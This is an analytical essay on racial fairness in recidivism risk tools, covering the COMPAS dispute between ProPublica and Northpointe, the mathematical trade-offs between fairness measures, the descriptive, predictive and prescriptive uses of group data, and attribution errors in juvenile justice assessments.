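# Describing versus deciding by group membership in machine learning: attribution errors in recidivism prediction

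## How recidivism risk tools work, and the dispute over COMPAS

A recidivism risk tool is a scoring rule or statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to face a new arrest or conviction within a set period, often two years. Courts, probation departments and parole boards across the United States consult these tools when making decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Each estimate is based on records of what happened to other people with similar characteristics, so statistics about groups influence decisions about an individual's liberty.

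In several American data sets, a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants have a new arrest on record. A criminologist may use that difference to look for causes, and a model may use it, openly or through other inputs, to make predictions. A judge who follows those predictions lets the difference affect what happens to a defendant. Much of the argument over risk tools is about whether a fact that is suitable for one of these uses is suitable for the others. The best-known dispute began in 2016 and was about a commercial tool called COMPAS.

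### From a person's record to a score

For decades before the 1970s, officials mostly judged risk without any fixed procedure. The CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020) describes the actuarial instruments that followed, such as the Salient Factor Score and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which have the assessor consider a fixed list of mainly historical facts, including sex, age and criminal history. The simplest are checklists in which each answer earns points and the total is the score. Angwin, Larson and colleagues noted in *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, that race was also commonly used to predict risk until about the 1970s.

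A regression model works in much the same way, except that the points come from data. The developer takes a file of past cases with known outcomes and searches for the weights that make the weighted sum of the inputs best track those outcomes. Inputs associated with more rearrests in the file get positive weights, and those associated with fewer get negative ones. For a new person, the tool multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a common form, then uses a formula to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

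A judge seldom sees that probability. Tools usually sort people into bands such as low, medium and high, and somebody has to choose the cutoffs. Statistics cannot settle that choice, because it depends on how many unnecessary detentions people are willing to accept to prevent one more crime. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, points out that across American tools the highest band can correspond to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%, and that officials often do not know what probability a label represents. The cutoffs can also change under pressure. After several defendants on gun charges in New Jersey were rearrested while awaiting trial, the state Attorney General's office pressed the courts to change the tool to recommend detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their predicted risk.

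The tools have spread quickly at the pretrial stage, where they estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. By 2017 a quarter of Americans lived in a jurisdiction with a pretrial tool, up from a tenth four years earlier, according to figures that Green cites. Angwin and colleagues listed nine states in which judges also received scores at sentencing, and described the case of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed to a plea deal of a year in county jail. After seeing COMPAS scores that rated Zilly a high risk for future violence and a medium risk for general recidivism, the judge threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Wisconsin judges are not supposed to lengthen a sentence because of a high score; the scores are mainly meant to identify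 candidates for probation or treatment.

### What goes into COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), in 1989. The company first developed the tool in 1998. The core product draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal.

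None of the questions is about race, but several of the inputs carry information about it. An input that carries information about an attribute the model is not given is called a proxy. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it was hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

The answers feed a number of scales. The one for general recidivism relies mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Northpointe keeps the exact calculations secret, but its own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the form of the violence scale, which is a plain weighted sum:

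violent recidivism risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The minus signs mean that people score lower if they are older or were first arrested later in life. Age has a large effect on the score. The guide gives the example of a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, a first arrest at 33 and no record of breaking supervision rules. He is in the third of ten risk levels. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would be in the eighth.

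The ten levels are deciles. Northpointe ranks the raw scores of a reference population, which it calls a norm group, and divides the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. Levels 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. On the general recidivism scale, using the guide's composite norm group, a raw score of −0.5 falls in decile 4 (low) and a raw score of −0.3 falls in decile 5 (medium).

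A decile score is a rank, so an 8 means that the person scored higher than about 70% of the norm group, not that they have an 80% chance of rearrest. The same person would get a lower score against a higher-risk norm group. The guide compares risk assessment to car insurance and describes it as "predicting group behavior". Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to questions from interested agencies, calls the tool decision support. In it, the company says that it expects staff to override the tool's risk level in 8% to 15% of cases and that each locality can move the cut-offs to suit its tolerance of risk.

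COMPAS ranks people by risk moderately well. A study by New York's criminal justice agency, the DCJS, followed 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 and found that the rearrest rate rose with each decile of the COMPAS score. The study did not examine race.

### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, a large jurisdiction that used the tool mainly to decide on pretrial release and had to hand over its records under state law. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The sheriff's office supplied scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 had been scored at the pretrial stage. The reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records running to April 2016. A check of 400 random cases found wrong matches in just under 4%.

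They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They grouped the medium and high bands as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide describes both as of interest to supervision agencies. To compare errors, they kept the 7,214 people with enough follow-up. The counts for the two largest racial groups follow.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
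|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

Nearly everything in the later dispute comes from dividing these eight numbers in different ways. The base rate, which is the share of a group recorded as reoffending, was 51% among Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% among white defendants (966 of 2,454).

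The false positive rate is the share of people not arrested again who had been rated higher risk. It was 44.9% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people arrested again who had been rated low risk. It was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. So Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low risk.

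ProPublica also tested whether other recorded differences between the groups could explain the pattern. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score in a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior record, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was rearrested. ProPublica's main conclusion was that the software was biased against Black people.

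### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected that conclusion, citing a different measure from the same table. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a higher score who had a new arrest, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The company argued that the tool treats the groups alike if a label corresponds to roughly the same rearrest rate in both, and that the unequal error rates are "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

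Academic critics of ProPublica made a similar point by comparing defendants with the same score. A tool is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group, so that Black and white defendants who score 7 reoffend at the same rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found in the Broward data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race. She also found equal PPV, which she calls predictive parity, at every cut-off from 4 upwards. The two properties are closely related, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity because one group's "high risk" band may contain more 10s and the other's more 5s.

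Rearrest rates for Black and white defendants with the same risk label did not match exactly. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, and ProPublica found that a high score separated riskier from less risky defendants somewhat better among white defendants. But the small gap in rearrest rates does not support the charge of bias, at least in Northpointe's sense of the word, because Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often at the same label. If anything, the scores were a little low for them. The same data contain a clear calibration failure between women and men. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men had a new arrest within two years, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's.

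The Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018), a submission from Britain's professional body for statisticians, came down firmly on Northpointe's side. It distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis. A medical test for an existing disease should catch the sick and clear the healthy at the same rates in every population, and it is then natural that a positive result means more in a population where the disease is common. In the Society's example a test is right 95% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and 10% of men but only 1% of women have the disease; a positive result then means a 68% chance of disease for a man and roughly one in six for a woman. Nobody would call that test sexist. Rearrest lies in the future, however, so predicting it is prognosis, and a prognosis should be judged forwards, from the score to what happens afterwards. By that standard COMPAS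 passes on race, and ProPublica had its conditional probabilities the wrong way round. (The Society gives the false positive rates as 58% and 33%. Those are not ProPublica's figures. They are close to the share of all Black and all white defendants who received a higher score.)

This seems right as an account of what a forecaster should aim for, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore error rates altogether, since courts also use the scores to decide how to treat people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that when people in one group who will not reoffend get consistently higher scores than their counterparts in another group, they have done nothing to warrant the difference.

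### Why the two findings go together

Chouldechova showed that, with base rates like those in Broward County, only a tool that makes no mistakes could satisfy both sides. The proof requires only the definitions above.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who will have a new arrest is pN. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN. These correct flags make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, which means that for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will not have a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

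FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5. The tool flags 300 of the 500 people who will be rearrested. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone flagged, so it also flags 200 of the 500 who will not be rearrested, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 180 of the 300 people who will be rearrested and 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of about 17%. The difference in base rates alone makes the false positive rate more than twice as high in the first group, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the tool misses the same share of people who will be rearrested.

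In the Broward data, the odds p/(1 − p) were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Under the formula, that difference alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9 because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested (72%, against 52% for white defendants), though its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this. The different base rates therefore made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable once PPV was equal, but they did not determine its size or how it was split between false positives and false negatives.

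Chouldechova calculated that if PPV stays equal and the Black false positive rate is lowered to the white rate, the tool must miss around 70% of the Black defendants who will be rearrested, up from 28%. The alternative is to give up equal PPV, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each race, which requires someone in the process to know the defendant's race and act on it. Raising the common cut-off does not remove the imbalance. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

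Kleinberg and colleagues reached a related result for scores that are never cut into bands. They require scores to be calibrated within each group. They also require the average score among people who will have the outcome, x, to be the same in both groups, and the average among people who will not, y, to be the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the average score over a whole group must equal its base rate, p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0. All the conditions can therefore hold together only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can come close to holding only when one of those two cases comes close to holding. The result applies whether a computer produces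 the probabilities or a judge estimates them in her head.

### What the dispute left open

Northpointe and ProPublica had both described the same table correctly, and mathematically, a tool that met Northpointe's standard in Broward County was bound to fail ProPublica's. This does not clear the tool, though people sometimes take it that way. The identity behind the result takes each group's base rate, p, as given. It holds however those rates came about, so it cannot explain why 51% of one group and 39% of the other had a new arrest on record.

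These numbers may not measure criminal behaviour. Chouldechova warns that an arrest is not the same as an offence, and that fairness tests like hers may mislead if the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. The Royal Statistical Society concedes in a footnote that the difference in recidivism rates might itself reflect unfairness in the justice system and society at large, which would not be specific to COMPAS. Green argues that the debate ignored this unfairness. He attributes the difference to segregation, the war on drugs, underfunded schools and the treatment of Blackness itself as criminal, and objects to saying that groups merely "happen to" have different scores. He also imagines a tool that predicts every case correctly. It would meet every fairness condition discussed above but still label a larger share of Black people high risk.

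The formula also doesn't determine what a court may do with the scores, and small changes in that policy matter a great deal. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Under this rule, among people who will not be rearrested, the average gap in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. With Broward's error rates and a range from nothing to twelve months in jail, Black defendants who will not be rearrested would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who will not be. Federal probation officers, by contrast, use a tool of this kind to decide who gets more help after release. In that setting, a false positive gives someone a place in a programme they may not have needed, and the group with the higher false positive rate gets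 more of those places.

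## Describing a group difference, predicting from it and acting on it

A court can use the same score to give one defendant a place on a programme and to keep another in jail, so a prediction alone does not settle what the court should do. Similarly, the group statistics behind a prediction do not settle the prediction by themselves. To keep these steps separate, let Y be 1 if a person is arrested again within the set period and 0 otherwise, let G be the person's group, and let X be everything else in the file, such as age and prior arrests.

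### Three uses of a group category

An explanatory use of G describes a difference between groups or looks for its causes. The description compares two conditional probabilities:

P(Y = 1 | G = a) and P(Y = 1 | G = b)

In Broward County, the recidivism rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Looking for the causes of this gap means asking how it would change if something else were different, for instance if both groups had the same job prospects.

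A predictive use makes G an input when someone estimates the outcome for a new person:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g)

A prescriptive use lets G affect what happens to the person. A decision rule d(X, G) takes a person's record and group and returns an action, such as release or detention. In the simplest case, d(x, a) ≠ d(x, b) for some x, so two people with the same record are treated differently because of their groups. A court can do this openly, by setting a separate cut-off for each group, or through a score, by detaining everyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold t when the estimate depends on G.

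Other authors draw similar distinctions. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what the world would be like if something were changed. They dislike calling causal work "explanation", because a randomised trial can measure a drug's effect without explaining how the drug works. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, treat description, prediction, causal inference and decision as mathematically distinct tasks. Explanatory use, as defined above, includes both description and causal inference, since both use the category to understand a pattern without scoring anyone. The word "prescriptive" comes from data analytics, where it describes systems that recommend an action, such as which film to watch (*Foundations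 and Scoping of Data Science*, 2023). It needs a wider meaning for group categories, because a rule can treat groups differently even if nobody set out to recommend that.

### What each step takes for granted

Describing a group difference does not explain what caused it. Sosa and Betancourt prove a general version of this. If two states of the world would produce the same data but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however much data or computing power the analyst has. A gap of 12 percentage points could come from unequal job prospects or unequal policing, and the table of arrests might look the same either way.

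Nor does a gap in base rates show that G is any use for prediction. Take an invented county where 60% of people with a prior arrest and 30% of people without one have a new arrest, whatever their group. Suppose 70% of group a and 30% of group b have a prior arrest. The base rates are then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 for group a
0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39 for group b

These match the Broward rates to the percentage point. But once a forecaster in this county knows whether a defendant has a prior arrest, knowing the defendant's group does not improve the forecast.

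Where G does carry extra information in the old file, using it for next year's defendants assumes they will face the same conditions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the phrase "zombie predictions" for what happens when they don't. A tool built on data from before a bail reform, or before a county introduced new pretrial services, can keep overestimating risk after the change has lowered it.

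Acting on a prediction requires a value judgement. Suppose a court counts a new arrest as a harm of size H and a detention as a harm of size K, and that detention is certain to prevent the arrest. Detaining someone with risk p avoids an expected harm of p × H but causes a harm of K, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than K/H. Two courts can therefore reach different decisions from the same prediction without either making a statistical mistake. At a risk of 30%, a court that thinks a detention is one tenth as bad as a new arrest should detain, while a court that thinks it is half as bad should release.

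The number of judgements grows with the number of options. *Triage Score* (2026), which develops a pretrial risk instrument, considers four possible decisions with two possible outcomes each, so somebody has to supply eight utilities before the data can be used to recommend a decision. The choice of what to count matters as much as the numbers. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) works through a choice between release, supervised release and detention, in which a loss function with no separate penalty for harm to the arrestee or to the public always results in detention. Adding a large enough penalty for harm to the arrestee results in release.

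The calculation with K and H also assumed that detention works, which is a causal premise. Predictions do not provide such premises. Hernán and colleagues observe that a past stay in hospital helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but nobody would try to save these patients by refusing to admit them. Sometimes the causal premise is already known. Liu and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because everyone knows what umbrellas do. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know what the drug will do to this patient. Pretrial detention is fairly similar to the umbrella, at least in the short run, since a person in jail has little opportunity to commit a crime outside it. Supervised release is more like the drug, because the decision depends on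 how it will affect the person released.

### The older contrast in statistics

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before COMPAS. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new or future observations. She criticises many fields for assuming that a model good at one must be good at the other. She traces the difference to measurement, since theories are about constructs, such as offending, while data contain measurements, such as arrests. Someone testing a theory wants the fitted function to match the causal relation between the constructs, whereas a forecaster can use any function that predicts new measurements well.

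Several practical differences follow. A forecaster can rely on mere association and let the data choose the form of the model, but can use only what is known at the time of prediction. Shmueli's example is wine. The barrel may help to explain a vintage's quality, but it is no help to someone forecasting that quality while the grapes are on the vine. The two modellers also trade off errors differently. For a new case, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

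expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias comes from using the wrong model, and Var(f̂) comes from estimating the model f̂ from a limited sample. An explanatory modeller tries above all to minimise bias. A forecaster minimises the sum of bias and estimation variance, and will accept a false model whose estimates vary less because it can predict better than the true one.

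Whether the most accurate model includes group membership is poor evidence about what causes the gap in rearrest between groups. Suppose that discrimination in hiring raises rearrest a little in one group. In a small dataset, the estimate of that effect may be so noisy that leaving group membership out improves the forecasts. In a large dataset, including it may improve the forecasts simply because it is correlated with something nobody recorded.

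Shmueli's contrast does not cover decisions, though she notes that the social-science papers she describes often add policy recommendations to their conclusions about causes. Those recommendations tend to rely on further premises that the papers do not examine.

### Whether one must explain a pattern before projecting it

In *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, Emerick and Hildebrand divide the usual defence of a social policy into a descriptive, an inductive and a normative step. In a typical argument for racial profiling, the descriptive step is that members of race R commit crime C at a higher observed rate than others. The inductive step is that they will continue to do so, and the normative step is that police should therefore give them more attention. An argument for affirmative action can take the same form, with the premises that socioeconomic gaps exist between races and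 will continue if left unchecked, and the conclusion that society ought to correct them by directing resources to the disadvantaged groups. The steps correspond roughly to the explanatory, predictive and prescriptive uses, except that the inductive step projects a rate for a whole group rather than making an estimate for a particular person.

Critics of profiling mostly object to its statistics or its ethics, but the philosophers Emerick and Hildebrand object to its inductive reasoning. They start with two inferences adapted from Nelson Goodman. The first is that the next piece of copper will expand when heated, since every piece so far has. The second is that the next man to enter a room will be a third son, since every man in it so far has been one. The first inference is good because laws of nature underlie the pattern. The second would be good only in unusual social circumstances, such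 as if the room were reserved for a society of third sons.

Emerick and Hildebrand argue that patterns involving social categories depend heavily on background conditions. The categories change over time and have vague boundaries. People also change their behaviour in response to how others classify them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. So anyone who wants to base policy on a social regularity must be able to explain why it holds, check that the same conditions apply to the new cases, and consider whether the policy will disturb those conditions. Emerick and Hildebrand grant that someone who cannot explain a pattern but is sure it will last might be practically rational to bet on it, but they deny that this person could justify a policy that way.

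Looking for the explanation of a group difference also tends to reveal morally relevant facts. Michael Boylan gives the example of American life insurers, who charged Black customers higher premiums between 1920 and 1970 based on real differences in mortality. These differences had causes including inferior medical care, job discrimination and lynching, so the higher premiums added a financial burden to the harm Black people were already suffering.

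Profiling and affirmative action both take place against a history of racial oppression and its effects on wealth, but they have opposite effects on racial inequality. Police who search harder among members of R will find more crime there and less elsewhere, which seems to confirm the statistic they began with. The extra convictions also deepen the poverty that helped to produce that statistic. Affirmative action, if it works, shrinks the gap that justified it and eventually becomes unnecessary.

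Requiring an explanation seems too strict a rule for forecasting. An agency can compare a tool's predictions with new outcomes every year, and if the errors stay small for many years, that is decent evidence that they will be small next year, even if nobody knows why the pattern holds. But these checks cannot warn that conditions are about to change, and a new policy changes them. It would be more defensible to say that the need for an explanation grows with how much a policy will disrupt existing conditions, which heavier policing of one group would do a good deal.

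The two policies do seem to differ, but the inductive step explains little of the difference. Emerick and Hildebrand themselves call the explanations of the two gaps closely related. If the history of oppression justifies expecting one gap to persist, it also justifies expecting the other to. The policies differ instead in their effects on people, which belong to the normative step. Emerick and Hildebrand anticipate this objection and reply that nobody can foresee a policy's effects without understanding the pattern. That is a good reason to look for explanations, but it does not show that the profiler's projection is false or unreasonable.

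The remaining difference in the evidence is that profiling distorts the record people will later use to judge it, because police find crime where they look. Affirmative action has no obvious counterpart to this. The rest of the case depends on facts about particular programmes, which Emerick and Hildebrand say they have not examined closely, and they claim only a prima facie case. Their case would be weaker if there were evidence that a profiling policy deterred a lot of crime, or that an affirmative action scheme mostly helped people who were already well off.

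### Choosing interventions instead of forecasting people

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that risk tools should not be used for forecasting. They think the central ethical question is what the tools are for, and that the debate over bias and accuracy has drawn attention away from it. Early actuarial tools used historical facts, which predict fairly well but which no programme can change. Later versions added "needs" such as unemployment and drug use to guide treatment, but developers still chose these items by regression, which picks out whatever is correlated with rearrest.

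Barabas and colleagues use an example from Seth Prins and Adam Reich to show how a predictor can be mistaken for a cause. Intensive policing of a neighbourhood leads to more rearrests and more resentment of the police. A questionnaire that measures resentment, under a label such as "antisocial cognition", will then predict rearrest. Therapy for the resentment will not reduce rearrest, because the intensive policing continues. The reverse error is to dismiss a cause because it predicts poorly. If nearly everyone who enters the justice system is poor, poverty will hardly help to predict which of them will return, even if it is a major cause of crime.

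In their alternative, an analyst would still use machine learning to find features strongly associated with reoffending, but would treat those features as hypotheses about what to change. The analyst would then test interventions, by randomised trial where possible and otherwise by comparing similar people who were treated differently. By their account, a trial in Philadelphia found that light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. A matched comparison in Florida found that electronic monitoring reduced new offences, though least among violent offenders. Such evidence is scarce. One large survey they cite found that only 16% of the criminal justice interventions evaluated in the United States had gone through a randomised experiment.

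An obvious objection is that a judge at a bail hearing must decide that day whether to release the defendant and can't wait for research on the causes of crime. Barabas and colleagues answer that a bail hearing is also an intervention, so the judge should ask whom to release and under what conditions. They cite evidence that high cash bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long run. This is a fair correction to the comparison of detention with carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. But deciding whom to release still requires some estimate about the individual.

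What the proposal changes is the thing to estimate. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, set out the two options as formulas. Let Y(0) be the outcome without an intervention and Y(1) the outcome with it. If Y counts rearrests, the rules are

prediction view: intervene if E[Y(0) | X] > t
policy intervention view: intervene if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

The prediction view selects people who would do badly if left alone, while the policy intervention view selects those for whom the intervention makes the most difference. Both condition on X, so both involve a forecast about someone with this defendant's record.

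The two rules can select different people. For a time, Cook County, Illinois, recommended supervised release for defendants whose scores on a pretrial tool passed certain thresholds. Liu and colleagues estimated how much this supervision, which meant electronic monitoring, reduced missed court dates. The estimated average effect was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, and larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A rule based on effects would therefore tend to shift monitoring towards white non-Hispanic defendants. Whether that favours them depends on whether one considers monitoring a form of help. Liu and colleagues warn that the estimates are too preliminary to support a policy.

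They also give reasons for sometimes using baseline risk, which is much easier to estimate than an effect. A programme may also want to put the worst-off first even if others would gain more. Barabas and colleagues are most persuasive about treatment and supervision, where the effect can't be assumed, and less so on the narrow question of whether a dangerous person will hurt someone before trial.

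### Four cases

A bias audit by race is an explanatory use. ProPublica needed each defendant's race to compare false positive rates, but nobody's release depended on the comparison. Some audits also require estimates of outcomes that nobody observed. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) explains that measuring the disparate impact of bail decisions in New York City amounts to learning the average outcome for each race if judges released everyone, which is difficult because nobody observes what detained defendants would have done. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that organisations often lack race labels, partly because European privacy law restricts their collection, and that many estimate them statistically instead. Collecting or estimating labels exposes people to misclassification and loss of privacy, so an audit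 can harm people even when it isn't used to make decisions about them.

Suppose a probation office gives treatment places to the people with the highest scores, and G is one of the inputs. This is a prescriptive use, because G can decide which of two people with the same record gets a place. It is still prescriptive when the aim is to help, though that aim may well affect whether the practice is acceptable. Agencies already use scores to allocate help. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes a model that ranked police officers for preventive training and counselling, and another in New Zealand that identified newborns at high risk of maltreatment to give them priority for preventive services. Help can be hard to distinguish from surveillance. Supervised release meant electronic monitoring in Cook County, but a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services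 under the same name.

If a court uses that score to detain people, the estimate P(Y = 1 | X, G) does not change. But while the probation office had to assume that treatment would benefit the people it chose, the court has to assume that it may jail someone, whom the law presumes innocent, for something they have not yet done. However accurate the score is, an argument that justified using it for treatment does not justify using it for detention.

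A model fitted with race is harder to classify if someone then adjusts its output. If the adjustment is a separate cut-off for each group, the action depends directly on the defendant's own G. The developer may instead remove the group term after fitting, so that defendants with the same X get the same score and the same decision, and d(x, a) = d(x, b) for every x. But the racial data changed the weights on all the other inputs, and so changed which defendants the court detains. The designers used G to choose the rule, although the rule does not use G to sort defendants. Removing the group term therefore answers the objection that racial classification treats like cases differently, but not the objection that the state should never take race into account.

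### Whether an audit can stay descriptive

One objection is that auditing a tool for bias is itself prescriptive. People audit a tool because they mean to act on what they find, and correcting a racial disparity means changing decisions because of how they differ by race. Even the choice to compare races, and to compare false positive rates rather than some other measure, reflects a view about which differences matter. On this argument, a person who welcomes audits but rejects race-conscious decisions is inconsistent.

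The objection is right about the correction and right that an audit has a purpose. But the finding and the correction need not rest on the same grounds, because the finding leaves open what to do. Northpointe could accept every number in ProPublica's table and still deny that anything needed correcting. Liu and colleagues note that unfairness in a deployed model can come from a badly chosen outcome variable, biased data or a decision that the model leaves out, and that the remedy depends on the source.

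So the distinction separates steps in an argument, and it is less useful for sorting whole activities into innocent and suspect ones. An explanatory use can do harm, for instance when published disparity figures change how readers see a group, and a prescriptive use can be fair. The distinction helps identify what supporters of a proposal still have to justify. Suppose Broward County wanted to respond to the gap in false positive rates. If it set a separate cut-off for each race, it would have to justify treating two defendants with the same record differently. If it stopped using scores for detention, it would treat the two defendants alike, but it would have to show that judges would do better without the scores.

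## Attribution errors about persons, groups and model coefficients

Most people who read rearrest figures supply an explanation that the figures do not contain. They may attribute the arrests to what the people arrested are like, or to how employers, landlords and the police treat them. An attribution error is the mistake of explaining an outcome by the nature of a person or group when circumstances or other people's actions produced it.

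Attribution errors can concern persons, groups or model coefficients. A probation officer may read a boy's robbery as a sign of bad character when his situation accounts for it. A newspaper reader may take a gap in crime rates between two groups for an intrinsic difference when social interaction produced it. An analyst may take the coefficient on race in a regression for the effect of race. Someone can avoid one of these errors and still make another, and exposing each takes different evidence.

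### Conduct read as character

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" for people's tendency to overrate character and underrate the situation when they explain what others do. In an experiment, he, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the quizmaster and the other to be the contestant. The quizmasters wrote hard questions from their own knowledge, and the contestants missed many of them. Contestants and onlookers rated the quizmasters as more knowledgeable than the contestants, although they knew that the quizmasters had chosen the topics.

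Thomas Pettigrew extended the idea to groups in *The Ultimate Attribution Error* (1979). He proposed that prejudiced people attribute a bad act by a member of another group to that person's disposition, which they often assume is innate. They explain away a good act as luck, unusual effort or an exception to the rule. Miles Hewstone reviewed the research in 1990 and found only limited support for the whole pattern, though people did tend to attribute another group's failures to lack of ability.

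These explanations matter in court because character seems more lasting than circumstances. An official who thinks a boy robbed a shop because of his character will expect him to do it again. In *Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders* (1998), George Bridges and Sara Steen looked for this reasoning in 233 narrative reports that probation officers in a western American state had written about young offenders. They coded the causes of crime that the officers gave as internal, such as a bad attitude or a lack of remorse, or external, such as family trouble or delinquent friends.

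Officers attributed offending to internal causes more often for Black youths and to external causes more often for white youths. One report described a Black boy who had committed an armed robbery as relaxed about his way of life and uninterested in changing it. Another described a white boy, also facing a robbery charge, as a frightened, easily led product of a broken home. When officers gave internal causes, they also tended to predict a higher risk of reoffending and recommend harsher sentences, even after Bridges and Steen adjusted for the offence and the youth's record.

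More than twenty years later, Beckman and Rodriguez (2021), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Official Perceptions in the Juvenile Justice System*, found much the same in 285 juvenile probation files. They included Latino and Native American youths as well as Black ones, and studied a decision made earlier in the process, whether to divert a case away from formal proceedings. Officials linked youths of colour to negative internal causes more often than they did white youths, and such explanations made diversion less likely.

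Neither study can show that an officer was wrong about a particular boy. Some of the boys may well have felt no remorse, and the officers had information about them that a researcher coding the files did not. An officer who had already decided to recommend detention may also have written a narrative to fit. The pattern across many cases suggests error, because similar offences got different kinds of explanation. It is harder to dismiss because two studies found it in different files and at different stages of the process.

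A fixed questionnaire can limit attribution errors but does not rule them out. Recording a boy's age at first arrest requires no judgment of his character, but COMPAS also includes questions about attitudes, and staff fill in some of the answers. Staff can also override the tool's risk level, and an officer's own explanation of the offence can easily affect that decision.

### Group differences read as race traits

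Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, made an influential American case for interpreting group statistics as racial traits. Prudential had cut the benefits on Black customers' policies by a third in 1881. In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), Hoffman collected tables showing that Black Americans died younger and went to prison more often than white Americans. He thought Black and white residents of the same cities lived under much the same conditions, so he ruled out conditions as the cause of the gap and attributed it to race.

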